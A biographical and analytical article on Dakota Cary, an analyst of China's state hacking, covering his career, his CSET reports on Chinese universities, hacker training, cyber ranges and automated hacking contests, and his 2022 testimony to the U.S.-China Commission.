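# Dakota Cary: career and research on China's hacking and AI programmes

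## Career from North Carolina politics to advising companies on China

Dakota Cary is an American analyst of China's state hacking. He studies the military and intelligence units that break into foreign networks and, more often, the institutions that support them: the universities that train their recruits, the companies that work for them and the laws that direct newly found software flaws to them. He is a consultant at SentinelOne, an American cybersecurity company, and a nonresident fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He began this research at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where he wrote a series of reports on Chinese hacking and artificial intelligence. In February 2022 he testified on the subject before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

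### From campaigns to Georgetown

Cary grew up in North Carolina and double-majored in political science and campaign management at the University of North Carolina Wilmington. He interned on a few campaigns as a student, then ran two, one for the state senate and one for mayor. After that he worked on property tax at a trade association. According to Georgetown University's alumni profile *Dakota Cary, SSP'20* (2022), he realised in this job that his interests lay in international affairs, but felt he lacked the background for a career in them. He applied to graduate schools, and his first choice was Georgetown's Security Studies Program, a master's programme from which he graduated in 2020.

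He had taken Mandarin classes as an undergraduate and kept studying on his own after his degree, and a language scholarship from the Georgetown programme paid for further formal classes. Technology was newer to him as an academic subject. A graduate of the programme, whom he met through its mentoring scheme, persuaded him to choose the technology concentration, and he filled nearly all his electives with technical classes. He also took a non-credit course to prepare for CompTIA Security+, an entry-level industry exam in computer security. *Dakota Cary*, a 2022 witness biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, lists a master's degree with a concentration in technology and national security, plus a certificate in Asian Studies.

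A careers seminar at Georgetown brought the two interests together. Afterwards, Cary made a note on his phone of his strengths and interests, including technology analysis, Mandarin and Chinese hacking operations. Several months into his job at CSET, he found the note again and saw that it described his work.

Cary's published biographies list no military or intelligence service and no degree in computer science. He came to the work with Chinese, a working knowledge of the technology and some practice in writing for officials. In Lostri, Cary and Patja's *Can Chinese Cyber Operations Be Deterred, with Dakota Cary* (2024), a podcast from the national security site Lawfare, he said while discussing nuclear command systems that he had no access to "high-side intel", meaning classified reporting. An analyst without that access has to rely mostly on documents that others can look up, so his claims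 are easier to check than a former official's, but he has to guess at whatever the documents omit.

### CSET, 2020 to 2022

Cary went to CSET after graduating, a common route because most of the centre's student researchers come from the Security Studies Program. CSET is a nonprofit think tank within Georgetown that studies how emerging technologies such as AI and biotechnology affect national security, and it writes mainly for policymakers. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, provided CSET's founding grant of $55 million in 2019. The grantmaker's main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

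At CSET, Cary worked on the CyberAI Project, which studies how advances in AI may change hacking and defence against it, and how far security weaknesses in AI systems endanger their safe use. One of the project's six lines of research follows other countries' cyber and AI efforts, and Cary's work on China fits there. John Bansemer, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had served in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, directs the project.

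Sources differ on his title at CSET. Georgetown's alumni profile, first posted in January 2022, lists him as a research assistant. The Commission's witness biography from a month later lists him as a research analyst, as does CSET's *Dakota Cary* page, which dates from after his departure. The simplest explanation is that he joined as an assistant, CSET promoted him, and the alumni profile kept the older title. No source gives a date for a promotion, but CSET's page is the better guide to the post he held when he left.

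The oldest report on his CSET page, *Automating Cyber Attacks*, is from November 2020, within months of when he finished his degree. Besides the China reports, he argued in *Scientific American* that the US government should designate civilian satellites as critical infrastructure. He and his colleague Ali Crawford argued in *The National Interest* for using federal prize competitions to spur American innovation in competition with China.

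### Krebs Stamos Group and the SentinelOne acquisition

Cary left CSET between his testimony in February 2022 and June of that year, when Georgetown updated its profile to show him as a consultant at the Krebs Stamos Group, a small firm that advised large corporations. Chris Krebs and Alex Stamos founded it in 2021, according to The Record's *SentinelOne to acquire cybersecurity consulting firm Krebs Stamos Group*. Krebs had been the first director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) until Donald Trump dismissed him in 2020, and Stamos had been chief security officer at Facebook. Cary told clients what Chinese hacking teams can do, what they are researching and how Beijing's industrial policies shape the teams' choice of targets, according to CyberScoop's *Dakota Cary* page. If a Chinese industrial plan names a company's product as a priority, hackers may well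 try to steal the designs.

On 9 November 2023 SentinelOne announced that it had bought the Krebs Stamos Group for an undisclosed sum. SentinelOne, which is listed on the New York Stock Exchange, sells software that detects and blocks attacks on computers, cloud systems and networks. It had more than 11,000 customers at the time of the deal. SentinelOne (2023) said that Krebs and Stamos would lead a new advisory group called PinnacleOne, which it described as "a think tank for hire".

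Cary almost certainly joined SentinelOne through this purchase rather than by changing jobs independently, although the company named only the two founders in its announcement. *Sleight of hand*, a report by Cary and Kristin Del Rosso that the Atlantic Council published in September 2023, still listed him in an author's note as a consultant at the Krebs Stamos Group. By 15 January 2024 he was at SentinelOne, according to a photo caption from The World (2024). To have made the move independently, he would have had to resign and join his old firm's buyer within about four months, the same period in which the acquisition took place. Others made the same move, including Micah McCutchan, formerly president of the Krebs Stamos Group, who became a managing director in SentinelOne's strategic advisory group, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Micah McCutchan* page. The one reason for doubt is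 that the smaller firm had laid off six of its 18 staff in May 2023, but Cary was evidently still there in September.

His titles since then have differed mainly in wording. He was a "strategic advisory consultant" on the Lawfare podcast in November 2024 and in the speaker's note for SentinelOne's webinar *China's Hacking Teams* (2024) a month later. In 2025 CyberScoop, a trade publication, listed him as "China-Focused Consultant" when he was one of four winners in the "Most Inspiring Up & Comer" category of its annual awards. Readers nominate and vote for the winners, so the award is better evidence of his standing in the industry than of the quality of his research. The Atlantic Council's current biography lists him simply as a "consultant" at SentinelOne. Brandon Wales, a former executive director of CISA, now leads the company's strategic advisory work, according to Lawfare's *Brandon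 Wales* page.

Cary's move from a university to a vendor gives readers some reason for caution. A company that sells protection from hackers benefits when its customers worry about them, and SentinelOne subtitled that 2024 webinar "Your Team vs 100,000". However, Cary had settled on his main themes by 2021, when no security company was paying him. Consulting also gives an analyst information he cannot share, which is a more concrete problem. In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso describe a foreign company that gave its software flaws to a Chinese government database and got nothing useful back. Their footnote reads "Proprietary insight from authors' work". Del Rosso worked at Sophos, another security company, so the insight may have been hers. Either way, outsiders cannot test it, and Cary and Del Rosso call the evidence anecdotal.

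### The Atlantic Council

Alongside these jobs, Cary has a post at the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub, the think tank's centre for research on China. He had it by May 2023, when a news item on the Council's *Dakota Cary* page described him as a nonresident fellow who had spoken to Bloomberg about Beijing's limits on foreign access to Chinese data. Nonresident fellows usually earn their living elsewhere and publish through the think tank, as he did with *Sleight of hand* while still at the Krebs Stamos Group. Governments, companies, foundations and individuals fund the Atlantic Council through donations. Its audience is largely officials and legislators, whereas SentinelOne's advisory clients are mostly executives, so the fellowship lets him publish policy recommendations that a consulting firm would have little reason to print.

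### Terms used in the study of Chinese hacking

Much of Cary's research concerns **software vulnerabilities**, which are flaws in a program that an attacker can exploit. *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021) divides the life cycle of a vulnerability into discovery, patching and exploitation. If the program's maker learns of the flaw first, it writes a repair, called a patch, for users to install, but an attacker who learns of it first can write code that uses the flaw to get into any machine running the program. A flaw is called a zero-day while the maker has no patch for it, and according to the Atlantic Council, many of the most important offensive tools depend on such flaws. Some danger remains after a patch is released, because hackers often exploit a flaw soon after its publication, hoping to reach users who have not yet updated.

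Knowledge of a vulnerability can be used for both attack and defence, so it matters a good deal who gets it first. Cary has therefore paid close attention to a Chinese regulation (the 2021 vulnerability rule) that requires companies to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within 48 hours.

An **advanced persistent threat (APT)** is a skilled hacking group, usually working for a state. "Persistent" refers to the habit of staying inside a network for months or years. When several break-ins share tools, servers or types of victim, security firms attribute them to one group and give it a label such as APT40, often before they know who its members are. Each firm has its own naming system, so one group may have several names. Microsoft switched from naming groups after chemical elements to naming them after weather, with "Typhoon" for China and "Blizzard" for Russia. Cary pointed out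 on the Lawfare podcast that analysts then had to work out again which organisation lay behind which name, and that some groups that seemed new to the public had been active for a long time.

Finding the organisation behind a label is a separate and harder step. For China, that organisation is usually one of two institutions. The **Ministry of State Security (MSS)**, the country's main civilian intelligence service, works through provincial and city bureaus. Its bureau in Jiangsu province was behind the group known as Turbine Panda, which according to Cary was named for the bureau's pursuit of aircraft turbine designs for a Chinese airliner. The MSS often hires contractors to do its hacking, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) notes, and it uses vulnerabilities that companies and researchers have submitted to the Chinese government.

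The **People's Liberation Army (PLA)**, China's armed forces, runs its own hacking units and once carried out much of the country's theft of foreign trade secrets. Adam Kozy (2022), who testified at the same hearing as Cary, says the MSS became the lead agency for economic espionage in the years after 2015, while the PLA was reorganising. He attributes this to the ministry's better technique and recruiting, and to its important role in China's trade in vulnerabilities.

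The MSS now broadly handles intelligence gathering, while the PLA prepares for war. Cary illustrated this division with two hacking groups in his interview with Lostri and colleagues. He attributes Volt Typhoon to the PLA. It breaks into American water systems and other infrastructure that hold no secrets worth stealing but would be worth disrupting in a conflict. Salt Typhoon got into US telecommunications companies and may have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. Cary said he was not sure who was behind it, but that such collection typically falls to the MSS or its contractors. This inference from the type of target is much weaker than identifying the hackers or their employer.

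**Military-civil fusion** is China's policy of putting civilian research, companies and universities to military and security use. The Commission found that the policy let the PLA's Strategic Support Force (its cyber and space branch until 2024) call on civilian data centres for hacking, as well as militias of technically skilled people from telecommunications companies, security firms and academia. The policy makes it plausible, but does not prove, that any given Chinese laboratory helps the state to hack. A university may train engineers whom the PLA later hires, take defence money for basic research, or run break-ins itself, and each of these needs its own evidence. Cary's first major report on the subject examined six universities whose ties to APTs ranged from recruitment to running operations.

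## Reports on AI research and hacker training in China

In *Academics, AI, and APTs*, which CSET published in March 2021, Cary tried to predict how Chinese hackers might use machine learning. Chinese state hackers had drawn on university staff before, so he reasoned that current papers from the same universities might indicate what tools the hackers would have later. His next four reports covered how China trains hackers and tests their tools.

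### Six universities with ties to hackers

Cary started from known hacking groups and selected six universities that had worked with them and whose staff, according to CSET's page on the report, were now studying machine learning and cybersecurity. This is a sensible way to draw up a watch list, but every university in the sample had known ties to hackers, so the sample cannot show whether such ties make a university more likely to do this research. Many computer science departments without these ties study the same subject.

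The strongest tie listed in The Record's *Chinese universities connected to known APTs are conducting AI/ML cybersecurity research* is at Hainan University, where a professor took part in operations with APT40. Intrusion Truth, an anonymous group that exposes Chinese hackers, had traced APT40 to the MSS bureau in Hainan. The US then charged MSS officers in the province in July 2021. According to Mind Matters (2021), APT40's front company used a university library as its address, which fits Cary's account.

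At Southeast University, a professor and an MSS contractor ran a hacking contest in 2014 that awarded points for breaking into real American targets. Malware from the contest also appeared in the breach of the US health insurer Anthem by the group Deep Panda. Xidian University has the most formal arrangement, a graduate programme run jointly since 2017 with the MSS office that managed APT3. The programme reportedly pairs students with MSS employees for practical training.

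Shanghai Jiao Tong University is linked to APT1, the security industry's name for PLA Unit 61398. APT1's hackers registered some of their infrastructure with the university's email addresses, and the university's information security school shared a site with a military base. University staff also wrote papers with members of the unit. Datamation, relaying a Reuters report, described several on network security and intrusion detection that anyone could find online. The joint papers do not prove that the professors hacked anyone.

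The main evidence for Zhejiang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology is that military hackers recruited there. This is much weaker evidence, since intelligence agencies everywhere hire from good technical universities. Cary had a little more evidence for each university. Zhejiang taught its students to write intelligence reports, a skill with few uses outside national security, and Harbin had clearance for top-secret government projects.

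| University | Linked group | Published machine-learning research on security |
|---|---|---|
| Hainan | APT40 | Early warning of attacks that flood a network with traffic |
| Southeast | Deep Panda | Defensive work, including spotting unusual network behaviour |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong | APT1 | Mostly defensive; some on finding vulnerabilities and guessing passwords |
| Xidian | APT3 | Finding, exploiting and patching vulnerabilities; detecting malware |
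| Zhejiang | APT1 (recruitment) | Attacking and defending AI systems, for example by corrupting their training data |
| Harbin | APT1 (recruitment) | Two papers, on classifying software bugs and analysing program behaviour |

Most of the papers focused on defence. However, two Xidian professors who claimed an affiliation with the security services concluded that machine learning was best at finding vulnerabilities, which also helps attackers. The clearest sign of official interest was an analysis of machine learning and cybersecurity that the director of a Shanghai Jiao Tong research institute published in a Ministry of State Security periodical.

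Open sources limited what Cary could establish. Hainan kept the websites of its cybersecurity school behind passwords, so he found little of its research. At Harbin, 49 of the 51 AI papers he found were about medicine. He argued that Harbin was probably doing security research in secret, citing hints in government reports and in the university's descriptions of its laboratories. He may well be right, but this reasoning makes a university look suspicious whether it publishes many papers or hardly any. A published paper also cannot show that a hacking team used the technique in it. Cary presented such use as a possibility, and said the papers would help to predict what came next if research moved from universities to hackers as it had before.

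Later researchers have taken up Cary's argument. Orange Cyberdefense's *The hidden network* states that Chinese academia increasingly supports state hacking, but it builds on work by Cary and a few other specialists, so it is only partly independent support for his view.

### AI classes in China and the United States

*China's CyberAI Talent Pipeline* (Cary, July 2021) compares how many Chinese and American universities teach AI within their cybersecurity degrees. China had by then certified 11 universities as World-Class Cybersecurity Schools. US agencies have a similar scheme, with separate certificates for cyber defence, research and operations, and Cary compared the Chinese schools with the 20 American universities certified in cyber operations. Eight of the 11 Chinese schools offered at least one class on AI or machine learning in their cybersecurity degrees. Northeastern University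 was the only one of the 20 American universities to do so, and its class was optional.

Cary's comparison lacks the course lists of two Chinese schools, one of them a PLA university, because he could not access them. His table also marks Shandong University "No", although his appendix lists a machine-learning class there. If the appendix is right, all nine schools he could check offered one.

On the other hand, Cary was generous in giving Chinese schools a "Yes". The University of Science and Technology of China had no class that combined the two subjects, but its students could take each separately. Beihang University offered its one relevant class only to doctoral candidates. For Wuhan University he had to infer the courses from professors' web pages, and his appendix entry for the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications lists research concentrations rather than classes. It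 is unclear whether he gave American students the same credit for classes outside their certified degree. Carnegie Mellon got a "No" for its master's in information security, although it is one of the world's leading centres of machine-learning research and a student there could very likely have found a class.

Without those four schools, China's score would fall to four out of 11, still well above one in 20. The difference in course lists is therefore probably real, unless the American count is badly off. The evidence is much weaker for the "growing advantage" that Cary thought China might gain. He counted schools rather than graduates, most of the Chinese classes were apparently optional, and he acknowledged that he could not judge their quality. He also left out American universities certified only in defence or research. He concluded that China's programme was new and haphazard, and would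 give it no significant advantage if the US government acted promptly. Thirteen federally funded pilot projects were already testing ways to teach the two subjects together, and he wanted the certifying agencies to adopt whatever worked.

### The National Cybersecurity Center in Wuhan

The same month, in CSET's *China's National Cybersecurity Center*, Cary described the largest part of China's training effort. The National Cybersecurity Center is a 40 km² campus in Wuhan with a cybersecurity school, a training centre, a business incubator and two laboratories that probably work for the government. A committee under the Communist Party's top body for internet policy oversees it. Cary wrote that China was short of 1.4 million cybersecurity professionals, which left its companies exposed and made it harder for the military to recruit.

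Cary estimated that the campus could train more than 500,000 people in a decade, but few of them would be new graduates. The school expected its first class of 1,300 to graduate in 2022, and officials hoped it would eventually produce 2,500 graduates a year. At that rate it would produce 25,000 in ten years, less than 2% of the shortage. Nearly all the others would come from the training centre, which had room for 6,000 people a month. Its courses are for early- and mid-career professionals, many of whom presumably have security jobs already, so the courses would improve the workforce more than they would enlarge it.

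China also wanted the campus to produce Chinese replacements for foreign software, partly out of fear of foreign spying. Cary identified a second motive. If the PLA attacks a program that it also uses, it reveals a flaw that the victim can then exploit against China. If the PLA runs on Chinese software instead, it can attack foreign programs more freely.

Cary was confident about the training but unsure whether the campus would produce inventions, and he thought its effect on innovation would take a decade to judge. The campus was still expanding in December 2022, when the architects Aedas won a competition to design its second phase, according to e-architect's *Wuhan National Cybersecurity Center Core Phase 2 by Aedas* (2022), but new buildings are little evidence of innovation.

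### Contests between hacking machines

In August 2016, seven teams' machines competed in Las Vegas in the Cyber Grand Challenge, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The machines searched for flaws in their own software and their rivals', with scores updated every five minutes. They earned points for patching themselves without slowing down and for writing attacks that a referee program confirmed would work. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a contest against 14 human teams. It was ahead of some of them for the first ten hours but finished last.

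According to Cary's *Robot Hacking Games*, Xu Guibao, a senior manager at a Chinese government think tank, compared Mayhem's brief lead to the defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol by DeepMind's AlphaGo that year, and urged China to build similar machines. The first Robot Hacking Game took place in Wuhan in late 2017. Its organisers copied DARPA's event so closely that the teams decorated their server racks in the same style. Of the 22 teams, 19 were Chinese, and a source told Cary that one of these simply ran code that an American contestant had published. The National University of Defense Technology, a PLA academy, won.

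By 2021 China had held at least seven such contests, and the military was increasingly involved in running them. An MSS bureau and the education ministry managed the first three. A PLA university that trains military hackers oversaw a later one, and in 2021 a laboratory under the PLA's weapons development department ran its own. Cary thought this left little doubt about the PLA's interest. He was more cautious about the MSS bureau because it also protects government networks and may have taken part for defensive reasons. His claims about who ran the contests are among the best documented in his CSET work because the organisers named themselves in public. He had no direct evidence that hackers had adopted a machine from the games.

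The machines were also less advanced than the Chinese policy documents might suggest. Officials promoted the technology under plans for AI, but Cary explained in an endnote that neither the American nor the Chinese machines used machine learning. They followed reasoning procedures written by their designers. This explanation would have been better in the main text, since many readers of a paper from CSET's CyberAI Project will have assumed that the machines used machine learning.

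DARPA had not repeated its contest. The security writer Bruce Schneier called this inexplicable in a January 2022 essay about the Chinese games. According to Cary, DARPA had not repeated it because the agency uses its grand challenges to spur a field once, not every year, and had since split the research among separate programmes. He suggested that the United States hold public contests again, with prizes large enough to turn the winners into businesses.

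DARPA has since done something very similar, though it may not have got the idea from Cary. Its AI Cyber Challenge had $29.5 million in prizes, according to DARPA (2024), whereas Cary had put the Chinese prizes at about $50,000. This time the machines used modern AI, with help from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Teams had to find and patch flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In the semifinal in August 2024, they found 37% of the flaws and patched 25%. In the final a year later, they found 54 of 63 and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. In 2021 Cary had written that the technology was not trustworthy enough to patch software automatically, which was a fair description of the field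 at the time but is now out of date.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network, usually made of virtual machines, where hackers can practise attacks and defences without touching a real target. In *Downrange*, Cary (2022) found that 19 of China's 34 provinces had built or were building ranges. CSET published the report in September 2022, after he had left, and most of it covers five ranges with ties to the military or the security services.

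The most worrying cyber ranges simulate industrial equipment. An attack on a power station requires detailed knowledge of that station, and a replica lets attackers rehearse. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (2020), by Cary and Daniel Cebul, showed that attackers can reconstruct an industrial network from stolen data. According to Chinese state media, a range in Guiyang included industrial hardware and hosted national exercises in attack and defence. As of 2022, no government or security firm had publicly blamed China for a disruptive attack on infrastructure. Cary suggested that Beijing might be holding back as policy rather than for lack of ability. This is plausible, but the existence of a range does not establish whether he is right.

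Cary offers less evidence on AI. Some Chinese researchers were using reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning by trial and error, to find the route through a network that defenders were least likely to notice. Cary thought Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen was well placed to help plan such routes. It had a supercomputer roughly half as fast as the world's fastest, a range for AI, and partners that included PLA institutions and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Li Jianhua, a Shanghai Jiao Tong professor associated with Peng Cheng, also ran a PLA-affiliated laboratory that studied AI for attack and defence.

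The evidence shows that the laboratory could have helped hackers and that people there had the right connections, but not that hackers used it. In the summary above his discussion of the laboratory, Cary wrote that state hacking teams "likely" use it, but in the text, which is closer to the evidence, he wrote that the PLA "may" do so.

Later events have supported his interest in the companies behind the ranges. IntegrityTech had hosted all the Robot Hacking Games and was the leading builder of ranges that simulate whole cities. It was one of three Chinese firms that the US government indicted or sanctioned in late 2024 and early 2025 over alleged links to hackers who targeted American government and infrastructure systems. In *Simulation Meets Reality*, a talk at a conference held by Cary's employer, SentinelOne, Danowski and Benincasa found that all three firms trained people on cyber ranges.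 Better evidence about the ranges is also becoming available. Cary had to rely mostly on official publications, company announcements and job advertisements, but in *Critical strike*, the research blog netaskari examined leaked internal files from a Nanjing range company, including plans of a simulated network.

### The 2021 forecast about AI

In the summary of *Academics, AI, and APTs* on CSET's page, Cary predicted that AI "almost certainly will not fundamentally alter competition in cyberspace", but he also wrote that applying machine learning to hacking "may prove to be transformative". A few months earlier, he, Ben Buchanan and three colleagues had examined in *Automating Cyber Attacks* how machine learning could and could not change each stage of an attack.

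Both statements could be true, because AI might change how hackers work while the same states go on spying on each other for the same reasons. But Cary also wrote that machine learning could be "game-changing" in the competition between nations, which is hard to reconcile with "almost certainly". His forecast is difficult to prove wrong because he set no date for it and did not define a fundamental change.

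At the time, there was little sign of hackers using AI. Staffan Truvé of the security firm Recorded Future told The Record that they would turn to it once conventional methods stopped working well enough. He also thought their use of AI would be almost impossible to detect unless an attack was too fast or too large for humans to have carried out.

*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, published by the security firm CrowdStrike on 29 October 2026, described a China-linked espionage campaign against several high-value targets. On 4 December, the *New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using the same AI tool, ARTEX, to break into several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says the tool can automate attacks and lets hackers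 go after multiple organisations. Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026) quotes the *Times* as reporting that many officials and experts saw the breaches as a sign of a rapidly escalating threat.

This is still Chinese espionage against American agencies, as it was in 2021, and defenders are also getting better tools, as DARPA's contest showed. Both points could support Cary's forecast. However, most of his reports on training treated skilled people as the scarce resource, which is why a campus in Wuhan and a shortage of 1.4 million workers seemed so important. If a few hackers with an AI tool can do work that once took a large team, the number of trained hackers matters less, and both weaker states and criminals can attempt more. Most definitions would count that as a fundamental change. It is too early to say how far it has gone, but "almost certainly" was too confident,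 and his more tentative remark about transformation has held up better.

These hackers may also have obtained AI by a different route from the one Cary was watching. He expected techniques to pass from university laboratories to state hacking teams, but in the campaign that CrowdStrike described, the hackers used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and another commercial developer. Universities could still have contributed, but the campaign provides no evidence that any of the six was involved.

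## Testimony to the US-China Commission in 2022

On 17 February 2022, eleven months after CSET published *Academics, AI, and APTs*, Cary testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission about Chinese universities and what the United States should do about the ones that help hackers. Congress created the Commission in October 2000 to study how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security. The Commission sends Congress a report with recommendations each year.

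Alex Wong, the Commission's chairman, said it had not held a hearing focused on China's cyber capabilities for a decade. He asked how China would use hacking in a crisis, how its espionage affected American companies and counterintelligence, and what its conduct meant for international rules. Nine witnesses spoke on three panels, covering warfare, espionage and American responses. Cary was on the espionage panel with Adam Kozy and Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at the security firm Mandiant. The Commission had given him seven questions to answer in writing, four of them about universities.

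### A spectrum of universities

Cary's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Cary, 2022), ranks universities by how directly they help state hackers. The least direct help is teaching security to students who may go on to work anywhere. He put Zhejiang and Harbin near this end because they mainly supply recruits. Xidian, Hainan and Southeast came next because they combine teaching with practical work that helps the security services. He put Shanghai Jiao Tong at the other end because its staff both support operations and do research for the military.

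This scale is more useful to a legislator than a single list of universities with ties to hackers, because hiring graduates and breaking into networks call for different responses. Cary did not know how many universities belonged at each point, but thought most did ordinary teaching.

Cary's most serious accusation, that Shanghai Jiao Tong "almost certainly still supports operations", has the weakest evidence. The evidence tying its computers and email addresses to hacking emerged between 2010 and 2014, and by his own account such traces had since faded. He also quoted one of its institutes as working on "APT attack testing and defense" and called this a bold admission of hacking, but the phrase could just as well describe testing defences against APTs, which is routine work for a security laboratory.

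There is better evidence that the university trains people for the military. In 2017 the PLA's Strategic Support Force signed an agreement with six universities, including Shanghai Jiao Tong and Harbin, and three state-owned defence companies. According to Chinese state media, the universities would recommend talented people to the force, which would also recruit the best entrants from jointly run contests. This makes it plausible that the university still helps with operations, but "almost certainly" is too strong.

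Cary also wrote that security firms such as Beijing TopSec train military hackers and support their campaigns, whereas the big internet companies sometimes process stolen data for the security services, but do so grudgingly. He relied on the journalist Zach Dorfman for the claim about internet companies. He was careful about Huawei, the telecommunications manufacturer, pointing out that a deliberate backdoor looks the same as an accidental flaw and that a company that cooperates with its government does not need a backdoor.

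Cary was less careful when Carolyn Bartholomew, the hearing's co-chair, asked whether there were lines that Chinese hackers would not cross. According to the commission's transcript, he felt confident, even without classified access, that they had never hacked anything related to nuclear command and control, because it would be so escalatory. The risk of escalation gives China a good reason to avoid those systems, but it does not show that China has avoided them.

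### Sanctions on universities

Cary argued that putting universities on the Entity List would not slow Chinese hacking. Most hackers need only a computer, an internet connection and training, and export controls can do little to restrict these. He still suggested that the United States consider listing Shanghai Jiao Tong and Southeast universities. Other departments there may need advanced American equipment or work with American researchers, and he thought a listing could cut them off from both.

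The two positions are consistent, but he did not give the evidence that the second one needs. If the purpose is to hold back other research, the case for listing a university depends on what its other departments do, and he described none of their work. Having hackers elsewhere on the campus does not make a materials laboratory more dangerous. The Entity List also restricts exports of goods, software and technology, not research partnerships as such, so the effect on collaboration would depend largely on how cautious American universities became.

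Commissioner Derek Scissors had told an earlier panel that the list was "a licensing process" and not a sanction. He asked Cary to forget the "useless entities list" and say where universities would rank among the targets if Cary could impose any sanction he liked. Cary answered that universities with an operational role belonged near the top, but that China could easily hire the same people at another facility under a different name. Any sanction on a hacking team has this problem, though a famous university is much harder to replace than a front company.

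Other witnesses expected more from sanctions. Winnona DeSombre, a fellow at the Atlantic Council and Harvard's Belfer Center, wanted institutions connected to hacking put on the Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions list. She also wanted clear rules for getting off the lists, to encourage better behaviour. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations proposed Treasury sanctions on universities, companies and individuals that benefit from stolen intellectual property.

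DeSombre's proposal would work only if outside pressure can change how a Chinese institution behaves, which Cary doubted. Kozy gave Cary some support, saying he had heard that the APT41 hackers paused for barely two weeks after the United States indicted them. However, an indictment does little harm to a hacker who stays in China, and financial sanctions would harm a large university much more, so the episode is weak evidence about what such sanctions would do.

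### Visas, joint research and schools

Cary thought no American policy would separate Chinese universities from the state, so he put more weight on attracting and training people. He proposed offering visas to the families of people who immigrate from China. He described a video of a Chinese woman in Australia who answered a call from her father's phone and found herself facing a police officer, with her father in the room. The officer pressed her about a Twitter account and told her to stop her activity online. Cary reasoned that if a scientist's relatives also live in the United States, Beijing has less leverage over the scientist, and American employers can hire with more confidence.

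The proposal addresses a real source of pressure, but he did not specify which relatives would qualify or how many visas it would require. It would also fail in the cases that matter most if China refused to let the relatives leave.

Cary wanted joint research on cyber defence to continue. A repaired flaw protects everyone who uses the program, and a new way of detecting malware can help defenders anywhere, so he thought the United States might gain more than China. He also argued that working with a Chinese university does not make an American one more likely to be targeted, because Beijing's hackers choose their targets according to its intelligence priorities.

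This may be right about hacking, but it leaves out human spies. In its 2022 annual report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission described an MSS officer who allegedly worked with a senior official at a Nanjing university to cultivate people abroad, aiming to steal engine technology from GE Aviation. Academic partnerships offer convenient cover for such approaches.

Aaron Friedberg, another commissioner, challenged the idea of a shared defence. He said China was keeping its discoveries to itself and doing offensive research, and asked what the United States got out of the exchange. Cary answered that China does some of its offensive research at universities, where Americans can watch it and learn its priorities, and that Chinese researchers report many flaws to American companies. Neither benefit comes from joint university research, because Americans can read Chinese papers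 without co-writing them, and the people who report flaws are selling them to companies.

His remaining proposal was to expand computing education in American high schools and hold public contests to interest students in security. Preliminary CSET research suggested that just over 1% of high school students were taking Advanced Placement Computer Science, a college-level course. The share of high schools offering any computer science had risen from 35% in 2018 to over 50% in 2021. When Kimberly Glas, the vice chair, asked the panel for its highest priorities, Cary chose education. This is sound long-term policy, but a student who took up computing in 2022 would not finish a degree for several years.

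### Payments for software flaws

The figures Cary gave Friedberg came from an appendix he had submitted late the previous day. Many software companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report flaws in their products, and some use a platform to handle the reports and payments. One of the largest American platforms had privately given CSET data on its 2021 payments by country and asked not to be named.

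| Country of recipient | Paid in 2021 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $6.72 million | 15% |
| China | $4.22 million | 10% |
| India | $4.06 million | 9% |
| Russia | $2.05 million | 5% |
| United Kingdom | $2.03 million | 5% |
| All countries | about $44 million | 100% |

China came second, less than $165,000 ahead of India, so India might well overtake it in another year or on another platform. Cary expected other data to show a similar order and concluded that China's pool of talent rivalled those of the other leading countries. However, bounties are a rough measure of talent, because a payment in dollars is worth more where wages are low, and many of the best researchers have salaried jobs and never claim a bounty. Researchers in Nepal earned about two-thirds as much in bounties as those in France.

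The table is better evidence that American companies depend on foreigners to find their flaws, since 85% of the money went abroad. It is harder to tell how much they would lose without the Chinese researchers because, as Cary noted, somebody else might have found the same flaws later.

He then linked the payments to the 2021 vulnerability rule, writing that China had "effectively bought at least $4m worth of research for free" by making researchers report flaws to the government. The dates do not support this, because the rule took effect in September 2021 and covered only the last four months of the year. If the platform paid out evenly over the year, about $1.4 million went to China in those months, and some of that was presumably for flaws reported before the rule applied.

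A payment also shows only that somebody told an American company about a flaw, not that the same person told the Chinese government. In a case Cary described, an employee of the Chinese company Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software, and reported it to Apache, the American organisation that maintains it, apparently without telling the government first. Beijing then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months, according to DeSombre's written statement. The punishment may well have made others more likely to comply, but the case shows that compliance was incomplete. The $4 million figure also depends on Cary's reading that the rule binds individual researchers as well as companies.

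Even with full compliance, a bounty would be a poor guide to what the state gained. The American company receives the same report and can repair the flaw, which may leave hackers only a short time to use it. But some flaws would fetch more on the black market, as Cary pointed out, and the table leaves out other platforms and flaws reported directly to companies. The state's gain in 2021 could have been well below or well above $4 million, so describing it as "at least" that much was unjustified.

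The figure is more useful as a rough guide to what might pass through one platform in a full year if Chinese researchers obeyed the rule and also kept selling to American companies. They may not be able to do both, because the rule restricts sharing flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker, which could exclude an American platform acting as a middleman.

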